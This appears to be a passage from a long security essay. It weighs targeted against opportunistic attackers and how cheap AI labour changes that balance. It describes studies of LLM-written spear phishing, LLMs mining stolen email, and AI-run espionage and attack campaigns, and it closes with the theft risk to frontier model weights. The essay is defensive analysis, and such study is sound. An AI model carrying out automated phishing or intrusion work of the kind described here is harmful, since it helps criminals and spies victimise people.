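Targeted attackers sometimes fail. A week after finding the intruder in 2011, Lockheed Martin (2011) announced that it had detected the attack "almost immediately" and that no customer, program or employee personal data had been compromised. But two years later its cybersecurity director, Steve Adegbite, said the company had "almost missed it" because the intruder had valid login details. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), his team at first took the intruder for a new member of a department.

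Lockheed's team noticed the intruder because the supposed employee kept trying to open things and failing. The team watched for a while to learn the attackers' methods, then shut them out before they could remove anything sensitive. Threatpost also reports that the attackers had begun taking data out in stages, so some less sensitive material may have left. Security experts doubted at the time that Lockheed was disclosing the full extent of the break-in, according to SC Media's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach*. Lockheed sells weapons to the US government, so it had good reason to present the outcome as a success.

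Adegbite thought that keeping everyone out cost too much and that stopping intruders from leaving with anything useful mattered more. The attackers got past the login, but Lockheed's defence was still good enough to stop them from taking anything useful, which is all that absolute security requires.

The Defense Department responded to the RSA theft more simply, by replacing all its SecurID tokens, which made the stolen information useless against it. A year later, Alexander reported no related intrusions, which he credited only partly to the replacement. The attackers may never have tried the department's own networks, or may have thought that contractors held the same secrets behind weaker defences.

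Attackers who gave up are much harder to find in the public record than attackers who failed. An attacker who abandons a target has no reason to announce it, and to the defender looks the same as one who has gone quiet inside the network, as Coviello says government attackers do. A malicious email that nobody opens looks like spam. RSA's first letter says that EMC repels several attacks every day but describes none of them.

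Many organisations also fail to notice successful attacks. Coviello cited Verizon's finding that in 86% of the breaches it studied, the victim learned of the breach from someone else, such as the police or a customer. Outsiders rarely have a reason to tell the victim about an attack that took nothing.

Organisations that do notice attacks often keep quiet about them. Companies worry about being sued if they share sensitive details, according to Coviello, and government agencies tend to classify what they know, even about attacks on commercial networks. Alexander told the senators that some successes were too sensitive to mention in public. He supported a law that would require companies to report attacks, preferably while they were still in progress (Daniel, 2012, *DOD Needs Industry's Help to Catch Cyber Attacks, Commander Says*).

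The public record therefore makes targeted attackers look more successful than they are, though nobody knows by how much. It also leaves out the cases that would best show whether being better defended than others ever protects against them. If a foreign government gave up on the best-defended weapons maker in 2011 and copied similar plans from a weaker one, the first company may never have known about the attempt, and the second would have had no reason to think the attacker had tried another company first.

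## How can a defender tell which kind of attacker to plan for?

A victim sees only the attacks on itself, but to know whether somebody chose it, it would need to know who else was hit and who was spared. In December 2025, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three organisations where intruders had got in through Notepad++, a free text editor, after attackers took over the server that delivered its updates. Any one of the three might have put this down to bad luck. Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* reports that Beaumont had spoken to several victims and noticed that they all had interests in East Asia. The suspects are hackers working for the Chinese state.

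How an attack begins rarely shows a defender which kind of attacker to plan for. In July 2025, two Chinese espionage groups were breaking into organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A third group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2603, used the same flaws to plant ransomware, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that even Microsoft, which hears from many victims, did not at first understand what Storm-2603 wanted.

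The attacker can also change during an intrusion. Some criminals specialise in breaking into as many computers as they can, then pass the access to another group that does the serious damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the security company Mandiant's investigations of the previous year, reports a median of 22 seconds between the first infection and the handover, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance, so a company can't safely wait to see whether a minor infection becomes serious.

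Detecting no intrusions is also weak evidence that there are none, and it is weakest for the attackers a valuable target should worry about most. Mandiant's median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone noticed, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT staff. Intruders using one espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so when they find such an intruder they can't work out how he got in or everything he did. On NIST's scale of adversary intent, attackers at the lowest level don't care whether anyone detects them, while those at the second-highest level care a great deal.

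Brian Snow, a former technical director for information assurance at the US National Security Agency, said that computer systems keep working "solely due to the sufferance of your opponents", and not because of the security staff. Schneier relayed the remark in a 2013 blog post, *Phishing Has Gotten Very Good*, and agreed that most networks survive because most attackers are content with the least secure ones. "Solely" is too strong for Lockheed Martin, whose staff did catch an intruder, but a company that has never caught anyone can't tell whether Snow's remark applies to it.

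### Signs that don't depend on being attacked

Defenders can learn more by asking what an attacker would want from their organisation than by counting attacks. An organisation using *Cyber Prep*, a method described in MITRE's *Motivating Organizational Cyber Strategies*, writes down why an advanced attacker might choose it, then what the attacker would want, how narrowly they would aim, how long they would keep trying and what they could do.

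One sign that a firm may face targeted attackers is that it holds something valuable in one place and outsiders can see that it does. Coca-Cola was trying to buy China's largest soft drinks company for $2.4 billion when an executive opened an email that seemed to come from the chief executive. The intruders looked around for more than a month, and some experts think they wrecked the deal. A drinks company with worse security but no bid under way had no comparable information to steal. A firm can become a target the day it announces a takeover and stop being one when the deal closes.

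A defender can also ask who else could give the attacker nearly the same thing. A shop that stores card numbers is one of hundreds that could, so the owner of the only copy of something has more reason to plan for a targeted attacker. Size is a poor guide, because the criminals behind Zeus went after nearly all the largest American banks but would take money from any of them.

Managers find it harder to see that attackers may want their firm only as a way into another, so a supplier should probably start by checking its customer list for likely targets.

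Enemies with motives other than money are easier to spot, since they often make themselves known. Google's *New research* (2019) recommends its strongest account protection to journalists, activists, business leaders and political campaign teams. It also describes gangs that charge about $750 to break into a chosen account and keep trying for a month or more, so an enemy needs no technical skill. Google estimated that only one user in a million faces this kind of attack, but the attackers choose those users deliberately.

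Most organisations will find none of these signs. F5 quotes Verizon's 2013 breach report, which says some organisations will be targets whatever they do, but "most become a target because of what they do."

### Two ways of guessing wrong

Some invented figures illustrate the cost of planning for the wrong kind of attacker. Basic protection costs a firm $200,000 a year, and the firm still loses $100,000 a year to ordinary criminals. Protection built to withstand a state costs $5 million a year and, on a generous assumption, ends those losses. A state that attacks gets past basic protection 98% of the time and the stronger protection 30% of the time.

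An ordinary firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being attacked by a state, and an attack would cost it $20 million. A uniquely valuable firm has a 1 in 5 chance, and an attack would cost it $500 million. The table adds each firm's spending to its expected losses for a year.

| | Basic protection | Protection against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | $0.32 million | $5.0 million |
| Uniquely valuable firm | $98.3 million | $35.0 million |

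An ordinary firm that prepares for an attack by a state spends an extra $4.8 million a year to save about $114,000. Schneier made the same point about himself in his column on leopards. Presidents need bodyguards, but it would be foolish for him to hire them to guard against robbery or kidnapping, because the extra safety would not be worth the price.

The valuable firm that copies its ordinary peers does far worse. With no protection, it would expect to lose $100 million a year to a state attacker, and basic protection reduces that to $98 million. It may still score well in an industry survey. Jones, in *There's More than One Bear*, objects to such benchmarking because comparing a firm with others shows very little about whether its defences work.

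A firm that doesn't know whether it is the valuable kind of target can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Preparing for a state attacker unnecessarily costs $4.7 million a year, and failing to prepare when it should have costs $63.3 million. On these figures, the expensive protection is worth buying if the firm thinks there is more than a 7% chance that it is the valuable kind.

A few quiet years should not reassure a firm much. The valuable firm with basic protection has a 34% chance of going five years without a theft. If it notices only half of all thefts, its chance of seeing none rises to 60%. A firm that initially put the chance of facing targeted attackers at 30% should still put it at about 20% after five years of seeing no thefts, well above 7%.

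A defender rarely has to plan for the same kind of attacker everywhere. If the value is in one drug formula, a firm can buy expensive protection for the formula and basic protection for the canteen's computers.

### Advice that no evidence can refute

The 30% was a guess, and people who sell security have an incentive to raise such guesses. They can always argue that a sufficiently motivated attacker would get through. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why experience can never disprove this argument.

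Let $Y$ be the set of all passwords that will keep an account safe. If somebody breaks into the account, its password was not in $Y$. But no number of peaceful years shows that a password is in $Y$, because the break-in may come tomorrow. Now suppose an expert claims that a safe password must have some property, such as eight characters with a symbol among them. Writing $X$ for the set of passwords with that property, the claim is

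$$Y \subset X.$$

To refute the claim, a critic has to produce a password that is in $Y$ but not in $X$, and nobody can ever show that a password is in $Y$. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't count against the expert's claim. The same reasoning applies to firewalls, guards and any other precaution that somebody calls necessary.

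Milder claims have a similar problem. If people who take a precaution fare no better than people who don't, its supporters can reply that it makes no difference until an attack happens, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the comparison. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, a company with 1,000 employees would expect about one case every thousand years.

So precautions accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Someone who followed the usual advice to use a different strong random password for each of 100 accounts would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) extends the argument to organisations, where managers are easily persuaded that another control helps, but nobody can prove that dropping one is safe.

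"A state may be after you" is the same sort of claim, and so is Snow's remark. Herley's remedy is to name the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference, and "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague to be one. Setting a date also helps, because if a firm's managers predict that somebody will try to steal the formula within three years, they can turn out to be wrong. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he advises managers to describe the evidence that would change their minds.

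Google's study meets his standard, because it measured what happened to real accounts and could have found no effect. When Google suspected a sign-in, a code sent by text message stopped all the automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 100%, 99% and 90% respectively. Asking where the user had last signed in also worked against automated attacks, but stopped as little as 10% of phishing. Nobody who relied only on a security key, a small device that proves who is signing in, fell for targeted phishing during the study. A company worried only about bots could choose any of these checks, but the choice matters much more against phishing and targeted attacks. Google also found a drawback to stricter checks. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked.

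Insurers can pool evidence in a similar way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that, over eight years, the best quarter of large American cyber insurers had a ratio of claims costs to premiums that averaged 29% below the market's. It attributes this partly to the security measures they require of customers. But these insurers also choose their customers carefully, so some of the gap would exist even if the measures did nothing.

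Others reject Herley's standard. In 2017 Herley and van Oorschot extended his criticism to security research in general in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) replied in *Practicing a Science of Security* that the criticism relies on an outdated philosophy of science. Meteorologists can't make hurricanes to order, and palaeontologists can't repeat the extinction of the dinosaurs, yet both learn from careful observation. Case studies and mathematical models that researchers check against the world both count as evidence on this view. That is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore the RSA and Lockheed cases because they are single events, but it doesn't help much with a rule that nobody will give up whatever happens.

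A uniquely valuable target will struggle to follow Herley's advice, since it has few attacks to count and no similar firms to compare itself with. But it most needs to know whether its defences are enough, and Herley points out that a claim that they are is easy to refute. One successful break-in is sufficient, and the firm can hire people to attempt one. If they fail, the firm has learned only that it can keep out people of their ability. Herley also allows that neglecting any defence might be an unacceptable risk for very valuable targets, but he objects to giving everybody else the same list.

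### What else a singled-out defender can change

An attacker who wants one particular victim attacks when $G_j > C_j$, and barriers raise only $C_j$. A defender who can't raise $C_j$ enough can try to reduce $G_j$.

The simplest way to become less worth attacking is to hold less. A company can delete records it no longer needs, or divide a secret among several computers so that no single one contains enough of it to be useful. The attacker then has to break into all of them, as in one version of *FlipThem*. Backup copies make theft easier, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. Holding less prevents an attack only if the attacker knows about it. If the owner of a priceless painting lends it to a museum and hangs a copy, a burglar who hasn't heard will still come to the house.

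Some stolen things can be made useless after the theft. RSA offered to do this by replacing its customers' SecurID tokens, and the FBI attempted something like it by publishing the addresses that held Bybit's stolen coins. Issuers can cancel keys, passwords and card numbers, but nobody can cancel a drug formula or the plans of an aircraft. Knowledge of Coca-Cola's negotiating position would have become worthless within months without anyone cancelling it.

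Early detection helps most when the thief needs time inside. If the secret fits in one small file, detecting the intrusion within a day may still be too late. Mandiant's clients discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as warnings of a second, more serious intruder, and keeping logs for much longer than 90 days.

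A company targeted by a state may want its own government's help, since governments can threaten retaliation and so raise $K$, what the attacker stands to lose by attacking. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), Washington mostly leaves American companies to protect themselves online, and no agency defends them there as the military would against an armed attack. Companies that can afford it hire private firms, but a small water company often can't. A weapons maker can presumably get government help sooner.

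The remaining choice is not to create the asset. If Schneier was right to warn virologists that hardly any network can keep out a determined enough adversary, they need to consider theft before they run a dangerous experiment, because afterwards there will be a file to steal. Not creating the asset rules out its theft but also gives up whatever it was for. Sony could have avoided the attack by never making *The Interview*, but that would have given the people who objected to the film what they wanted.

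## Does cheap AI labour erase the difference between opportunistic and targeted attackers?

Most people don't need to worry about being singled out, because targeting them would cost an attacker more than it would earn. Klara, Herley's example of a targeted attacker, spends an hour on each victim, and even at the minimum wage she needs unusually rich victims to cover the cost of her time. That cost protects everyone else, including people who take no precautions, but only while researching victims and writing to them takes up a person's time.

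Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now research a person and write them a personalised phishing email. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this took about 34 minutes per person by hand, while software did it for about four cents, plus a cent in sending costs.

The table shows how the lower cost changes an attacker's calculations. It uses an average haul of $136 per successful phishing attack, which Heiding and colleagues take from an industry estimate, and the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which they use for criminals abroad.

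| | Cost per victim | Successes needed to break even at $136 each | Haul needed if one attempt in 200 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klara's hour | $7.25 | 1 in 19 | $1,450 |
| 34 minutes at the Russian wage | $3.10 | 1 in 44 | $620 |
| Software | $0.05 | 1 in 2,720 | $10 |

An attacker who can tolerate 2,719 failures for each success doesn't need to choose victims well. Herley's attacker needed one success in 20 attempts, and only one person in 10,000 was a good victim, so he had to find signs 500 times as common among good victims as among everyone else. If he needs only one success in 2,720 attempts, signs about four times as common are enough, which is a much weaker signal than a positive mammogram gives for breast cancer.

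The automated attack also comes close to Herley's definition of a scalable one. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building their tool took 260 hours, or about $16,120 of an engineer's time. The total cost is $16,620 for 10,000 emails and $17,120 for 20,000, so doubling the number of victims adds 3%. Ordinary spam is still about 6,000 times cheaper per message. But excluding the cost of the tool, Klara could reach 56,000 people for the $2,800 that once reached 386. To earn as much as Carl, she used to need victims worth about 200,000 times as much as his, and now she needs victims worth about 1,400 times as much.

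### Robbing both firms

Cheap labour also removes the attacker's need to choose between targets. The thief with time for one break-in a month spared the firm that cost $21,000 to enter because its neighbour cost $20,000 and had the same $100,000 to steal. If software does the work, he can rob both and make $159,000 instead of $80,000.

An attacker leaves defender $j$ alone when $C_j > G_j - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the profit from his best alternative. That profit matters only because attacking $j$ means giving it up. An attacker with time to attack everyone, like Cuoq's bear that can take both hikers, gives up nothing, so $\pi$ drops out. The first firm is then safe only if a break-in costs the attacker more than $100,000, as if it had no neighbour.

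Most attackers will be somewhere in between, and being safer than other people will gradually protect you less as an attacker's capacity grows. Suppose a criminal could profit from 10,000 people, making $1 from the worst victim, $2 from the next, and so on up to $10,000 from the best. If he has time to attack only 100 of them, he ignores anyone who would bring him $9,900 or less. Someone who would bring him $9,950 can escape with a precaution that reduces the criminal's profit by a little over $50. If he has time for 9,000, the same person needs a precaution that reduces it by about $8,950.

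### Do people fall for it?

Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing but didn't know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group that received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked on a link. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote for each person, and 56% for AI emails that a person checked before they were sent.

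Each group had only about 25 people, so these percentages come from three clicks in the spam group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. From that we can conclude that a good email gets more clicks than spam, but not whether software or experts did better. The experts also sent the same email to everyone in their group, so the trial didn't compare software with a person who had studied each recipient. Participants had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to look up.

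The researchers also had no good figure for how often a click leads to a payment, so they borrowed the rates at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. At the median rate of 2.35%, a criminal would recover the cost of building the tool after emailing about 10,000 people. At the lowest rate, the criminal would have to email about 54,000. The researchers say their profit estimates are probably too high because they left out the time needed to turn a click into money.

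Later studies examined what makes such emails believable. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used a language model to write phishing emails from public social media data. Participants rated them more realistic than ordinary phishing examples, with average scores of 4.17 and 3.77 respectively. Across 35 of the emails, those that seemed more personal also tended to seem less suspicious (correlation −0.49). *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examined which workplace details make AI-written phishing convincing, but its participants knew that the emails were simulated. Neither study gives a success rate for real attacks, because people rating an email read it more carefully than people clearing an inbox.

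### Sorting through what was stolen

Software can also do the work that comes after a break-in. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, observe that an attacker has nearly always had to go deep, putting a lot of effort into one valuable victim, or wide, doing the same crude thing to millions. They summarise the economics as

$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of preparing the attack}.$$

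Ransomware attackers hit many victims and demand payment for the return of their files, but a given victim might pay more for something else, such as keeping a secret. Finding out what that was used to require reading through each victim's files.

To test whether a model could do the reading, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct. A standard search tool found just over 300, with just under 70% correct. The tool cost $1.50 to run and the model $60 to $100. A stronger model, given each employee's emails together, worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Running the stronger model on all 150 employees' emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or roughly $20 per employee.

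The same team tested whether models make little-used software worth attacking. Criminals have mostly ignored small programs because finding a flaw in one with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less. A model examined 200 browser add-ons, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270 in all. It reported flaws in 54, of which 19 were real, and three of those were severe. That is $90 per severe flaw, not counting the time people spent checking. Only one developer replied to the team's warnings and fixed the problem.

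Carlini's team thought some of these attacks were still too expensive to carry out widely in 2025, but expected prices to keep falling. One small model was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been, at less than a hundredth of the price. The team also thought models of that time would do little for governments, which already had the resources they needed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a reason to doubt this in November 2025, when it reported disrupting an espionage campaign run largely by AI. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the software mapped the victims' systems, broke in, moved from one computer to another and analysed the intelligence it found. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks, thinks the campaign completely changes cyberwarfare. A narrower conclusion is that AI could expose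 organisations near the bottom of a spy service's list. They have been safe partly because even a rich service has too few skilled staff to attack everyone on it.

### The autumn of 2026

The FBI warned in November 2026 about ARTEX, an AI tool for testing defences that attackers had been misusing since at least August. The alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says the tool lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against many targets at once. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to controlling its systems in under three hours. One campaign took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another went through a backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, so the attackers didn't have to decide which looked easiest.

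Some attackers don't pay even the five cents. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack program that looks for AI models left open to the internet and uses them to plan its break-ins, so the models' owners pay for the computing. The security company Symantec caught the program by setting up a decoy model for the attackers to find.

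The British and American governments have both reported AI-assisted attacks, without publishing a count. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as part of a shift towards "largely automated" attacks. (The FBI now writes "super intelligence" for AI because of a presidential order.) The FBI did not name victims or culprits, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, though the American cybersecurity agency had said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated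 AI tools.

*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives the number of reported data breaches caused by unauthorised access. Businesses reported 166 in April 2026, 235 in August and 303 in September, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, a rise from about ten a day in September to about 52. The whole of the previous financial year had 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

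The table doesn't record whether the intruders used AI, but *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says that many of the attacks did. The October figure may overstate the number of separate break-ins, because a contractor and its client can each report the same one, and a single breach at a shared supplier could produce dozens of reports. But double reporting was also possible in September, so it would have to have become far more common to explain a fivefold rise. The count also leaves out banks and telecoms companies, which report elsewhere, so it may miss some break-ins.

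News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the rise to AI removing a barrier that had led foreign criminals who couldn't read Japanese to choose easier victims elsewhere. The Enron experiment makes this plausible. When Carlini's team translated some of the emails, the standard search tool found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin as in English, and about 30% fewer in Japanese, while the model did almost equally well in every language. If the explanation is right, Japanese firms became easier to attack without their defences getting any worse. It can't be the whole explanation, because attacks also rose in Britain, which had no such language barrier.

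### Old weaknesses, found faster

The British centre that reported the rise also makes the best case that less has changed than this suggests. Martin reports that the centre found attackers were using no new weaknesses, and that the AI tools could do nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't. The tools were faster, cheaper, more thorough and more persistent, but also noisy and so easy to detect. Nearly everything the centre had seen would have failed against organisations that followed established good practice. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) similarly concludes that old systems and weak security still mattered most in three attacks on Japan.

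Three weeks earlier, officials had not yet seen attacks increase in line with newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements could be true if attackers were mostly using old flaws that organisations had never fixed.

There is also a mathematical argument that defenders can keep up with a very large number of attacks. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, supplies it in Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. A worm makes the same attempt everywhere, so a defence that stops it once will usually stop it a million times. AI could make every attempt different. Suppose a target has $n$ defences, each of which fails against any one attempt with probability $p$, and that an attacker has to get past all of them. The chance that at least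 one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N.$$

If each defence fails 43% of the time, ten of them keep the chance of a break-in at about 0.1% against five attempts. Against a million attempts, 25 such defences keep the chance slightly lower. An attacker has to make about 315,000 times as many attempts to cancel out 15 extra defences. But this assumes that the defences fail independently, and one stolen administrator password might get an intruder past several of them. Lohn also concedes that extra defences can get in the way of people's work.

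In his second model, attackers learn, and a defence they have broken stays broken until the defender notices them, throws them out and repairs everything. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance that the defender notices any given attempt, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5%. This result depends heavily on how likely the defender is to notice. At 2.5% per attempt, the same formula gives about 70 successful attackers and makes a break-in almost certain. The British centre warns that future tools may be harder to notice than today's.

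These calculations all concern absolute security. They show that a firm with many good defences may withstand a very large number of cheap attacks, but they don't take neighbouring firms into account.

### The money still has to come out

Cheaper break-ins don't give criminals more money mules. Suppose a gang used to steal 1,000 bank passwords a month and had enough mules for 50 transfers. If AI gives it 50,000 passwords but it still has enough mules for only 50 transfers, the same number of people lose money. Withdrawals, rather than break-ins, then limit how many people the gang can rob, and being a less attractive victim still helps at that stage.

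That limit doesn't apply to every crime. A ransomware gang needs no mule because the victim sends the money, and blackmail over a private secret works the same way. The programs Markovic describes mine cryptocurrency on the machines they take over, which makes money without any payment from the victim. Software could also handle the correspondence that makes some frauds expensive. If a program answers the replies, Herley's Nigerian scammer no longer needs an absurd letter to put off sceptics.

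Defenders also use the same models. In the 2024 phishing study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones, though the test included only 18 of those. Richard Horne, the head of the British centre, says that AI is also helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The maintainers of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

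Attackers and defenders can't use the tools in the same way, however, as the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) points out. An attacker loses little if his software makes a mistake, but a defender's software might shut down the company's own payroll. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Somebody also has to act on what the tools find. The developers who never answered Carlini's warnings had been told about their flaws for free, and most of them apparently did nothing.

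The reassurance that attackers have gained no new abilities may not last either. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that progress in AI had changed their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC said this because two models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaws.

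### What still sends an attacker away

Relative security depends on attackers being unable to attack everyone, which is the condition AI weakens most. It also depends on attackers losing something when an attempt fails, and five cents is hardly a loss. Some protection remains where the last step of the crime requires a scarce resource, such as money mules.

The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, though highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. A thief will still take anyone's money, and a spy ordered to copy one ministry's messages still can't substitute another's. Cheap AI labour gives the thief no reason to want a particular victim, but it lets him attack victims he would previously have had to pass over.

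Opportunistic and targeted attackers still behave differently when a defence holds. A thief has no reason to spend $500 on computing to break into an account that holds $300, even if his software has never found an easier one. A spy will keep paying until the cost exceeds what the messages are worth to his government. So a household that nobody would once have spent an hour attacking now needs defences that work however well its neighbours are protected, but those defences only have to outlast an attacker who will spend a few dollars.

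## Are frontier AI models wanted by attackers who will not settle for something else?

Companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models, are far more tempting targets than an ordinary household. A model's abilities are stored in its *weights*, the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The trained weights are a very large file, and anyone who copies it and has enough computers can run the model without the developer's consent.

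Frontier AI companies show most of the signs that a defender should plan for a targeted attacker. Each keeps valuable models in a few places, and outsiders know about them because the companies advertise what the models can do. Few other companies own anything comparable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by an international group of experts, estimates that developing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the report, would-be thieves will probably range from amateur hackers to states.

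Someone who stole a frontier model would avoid the cost of training one and could remove the safeguards that stop it from helping with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could erase a country's technological lead, which may amount to years. Ordinary criminals would probably gain less, since they would need a data centre to run the model or a buyer who had one. They could still demand a ransom for not publishing the model.

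States have more use for the weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from automating AI research itself, which gives states strong reasons to acquire such models or to keep rivals from having them. A state that wants a capable model may accept any of several, but one that wants to hold back the leading lab has to attack that lab.

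The labs have begun to prepare for spies by hiring from American intelligence agencies, Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. She quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed threats, as saying that Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries. That claim helps his company's sales, but he may well be right.

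### RAND's five levels

Most of the debate about protecting weights uses a scale from RAND, an American research institute with long ties to US national security work. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published it in a 2024 report. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, they identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff. They then estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker and described the security needed against each class.

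| Level | Whom the defence should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
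| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This scale measures absolute security, so a lab's level doesn't rise when its rivals are careless. The top level, SL5, also offers weaker assurance than the others. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the operations it is meant to stop.

Levels 4 and 5 differ partly in how much the attacker focuses on the target. The same agency might run both kinds of operation, spending a hundred times as much on a top priority. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 5 as the case where "you are the priority target" of a state. To choose between the two levels, a lab therefore has to estimate both how skilled a foreign government's hackers are and how much that government wants the lab's model.

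Later work has extended the scale. The March 2026 first draft of a standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns level 5 into specific requirements. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same method to a lab's research ideas, listing 44 ways to steal them and defining its own five levels.

Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are smaller. A lab can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data can leave the building. If the weights took up two terabytes (an invented size), sending them through a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about six months. Limiting the connection doesn't protect a research idea that someone can see on a screen or mention in a brief conversation.

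### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below Rand's security level 3 (SL-3), which is roughly enough to keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently confirm the report.

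Anthropic disputed the account, saying RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, since a company hides some defences from thieves and therefore from outside reviewers. But outsiders can't see hidden weaknesses either, so a review with full access might have given a lower rating.

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic itself described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine several previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could stop them, though it was investing heavily to be able to. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the safeguards are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The dispute with the Financial Times is therefore about whether Anthropic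 has reached level 3, and nobody is claiming that it has reached level 4.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy whose list of attackers in scope ended with "state-sponsored programs that use broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The policy therefore covered states that attack everybody, but not a state that had singled out Anthropic. A targeted attack is the more likely problem for a company with something that few others have.

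Outsiders can't easily check how good the existing protection is. The blogger counts ten controls in the August report, including a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. It has a good reason to withhold these details from thieves, but customers and governments then have to trust Anthropic's own account of its security.

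Other developers may have even weaker security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some had publicly committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

### What thieves have taken so far

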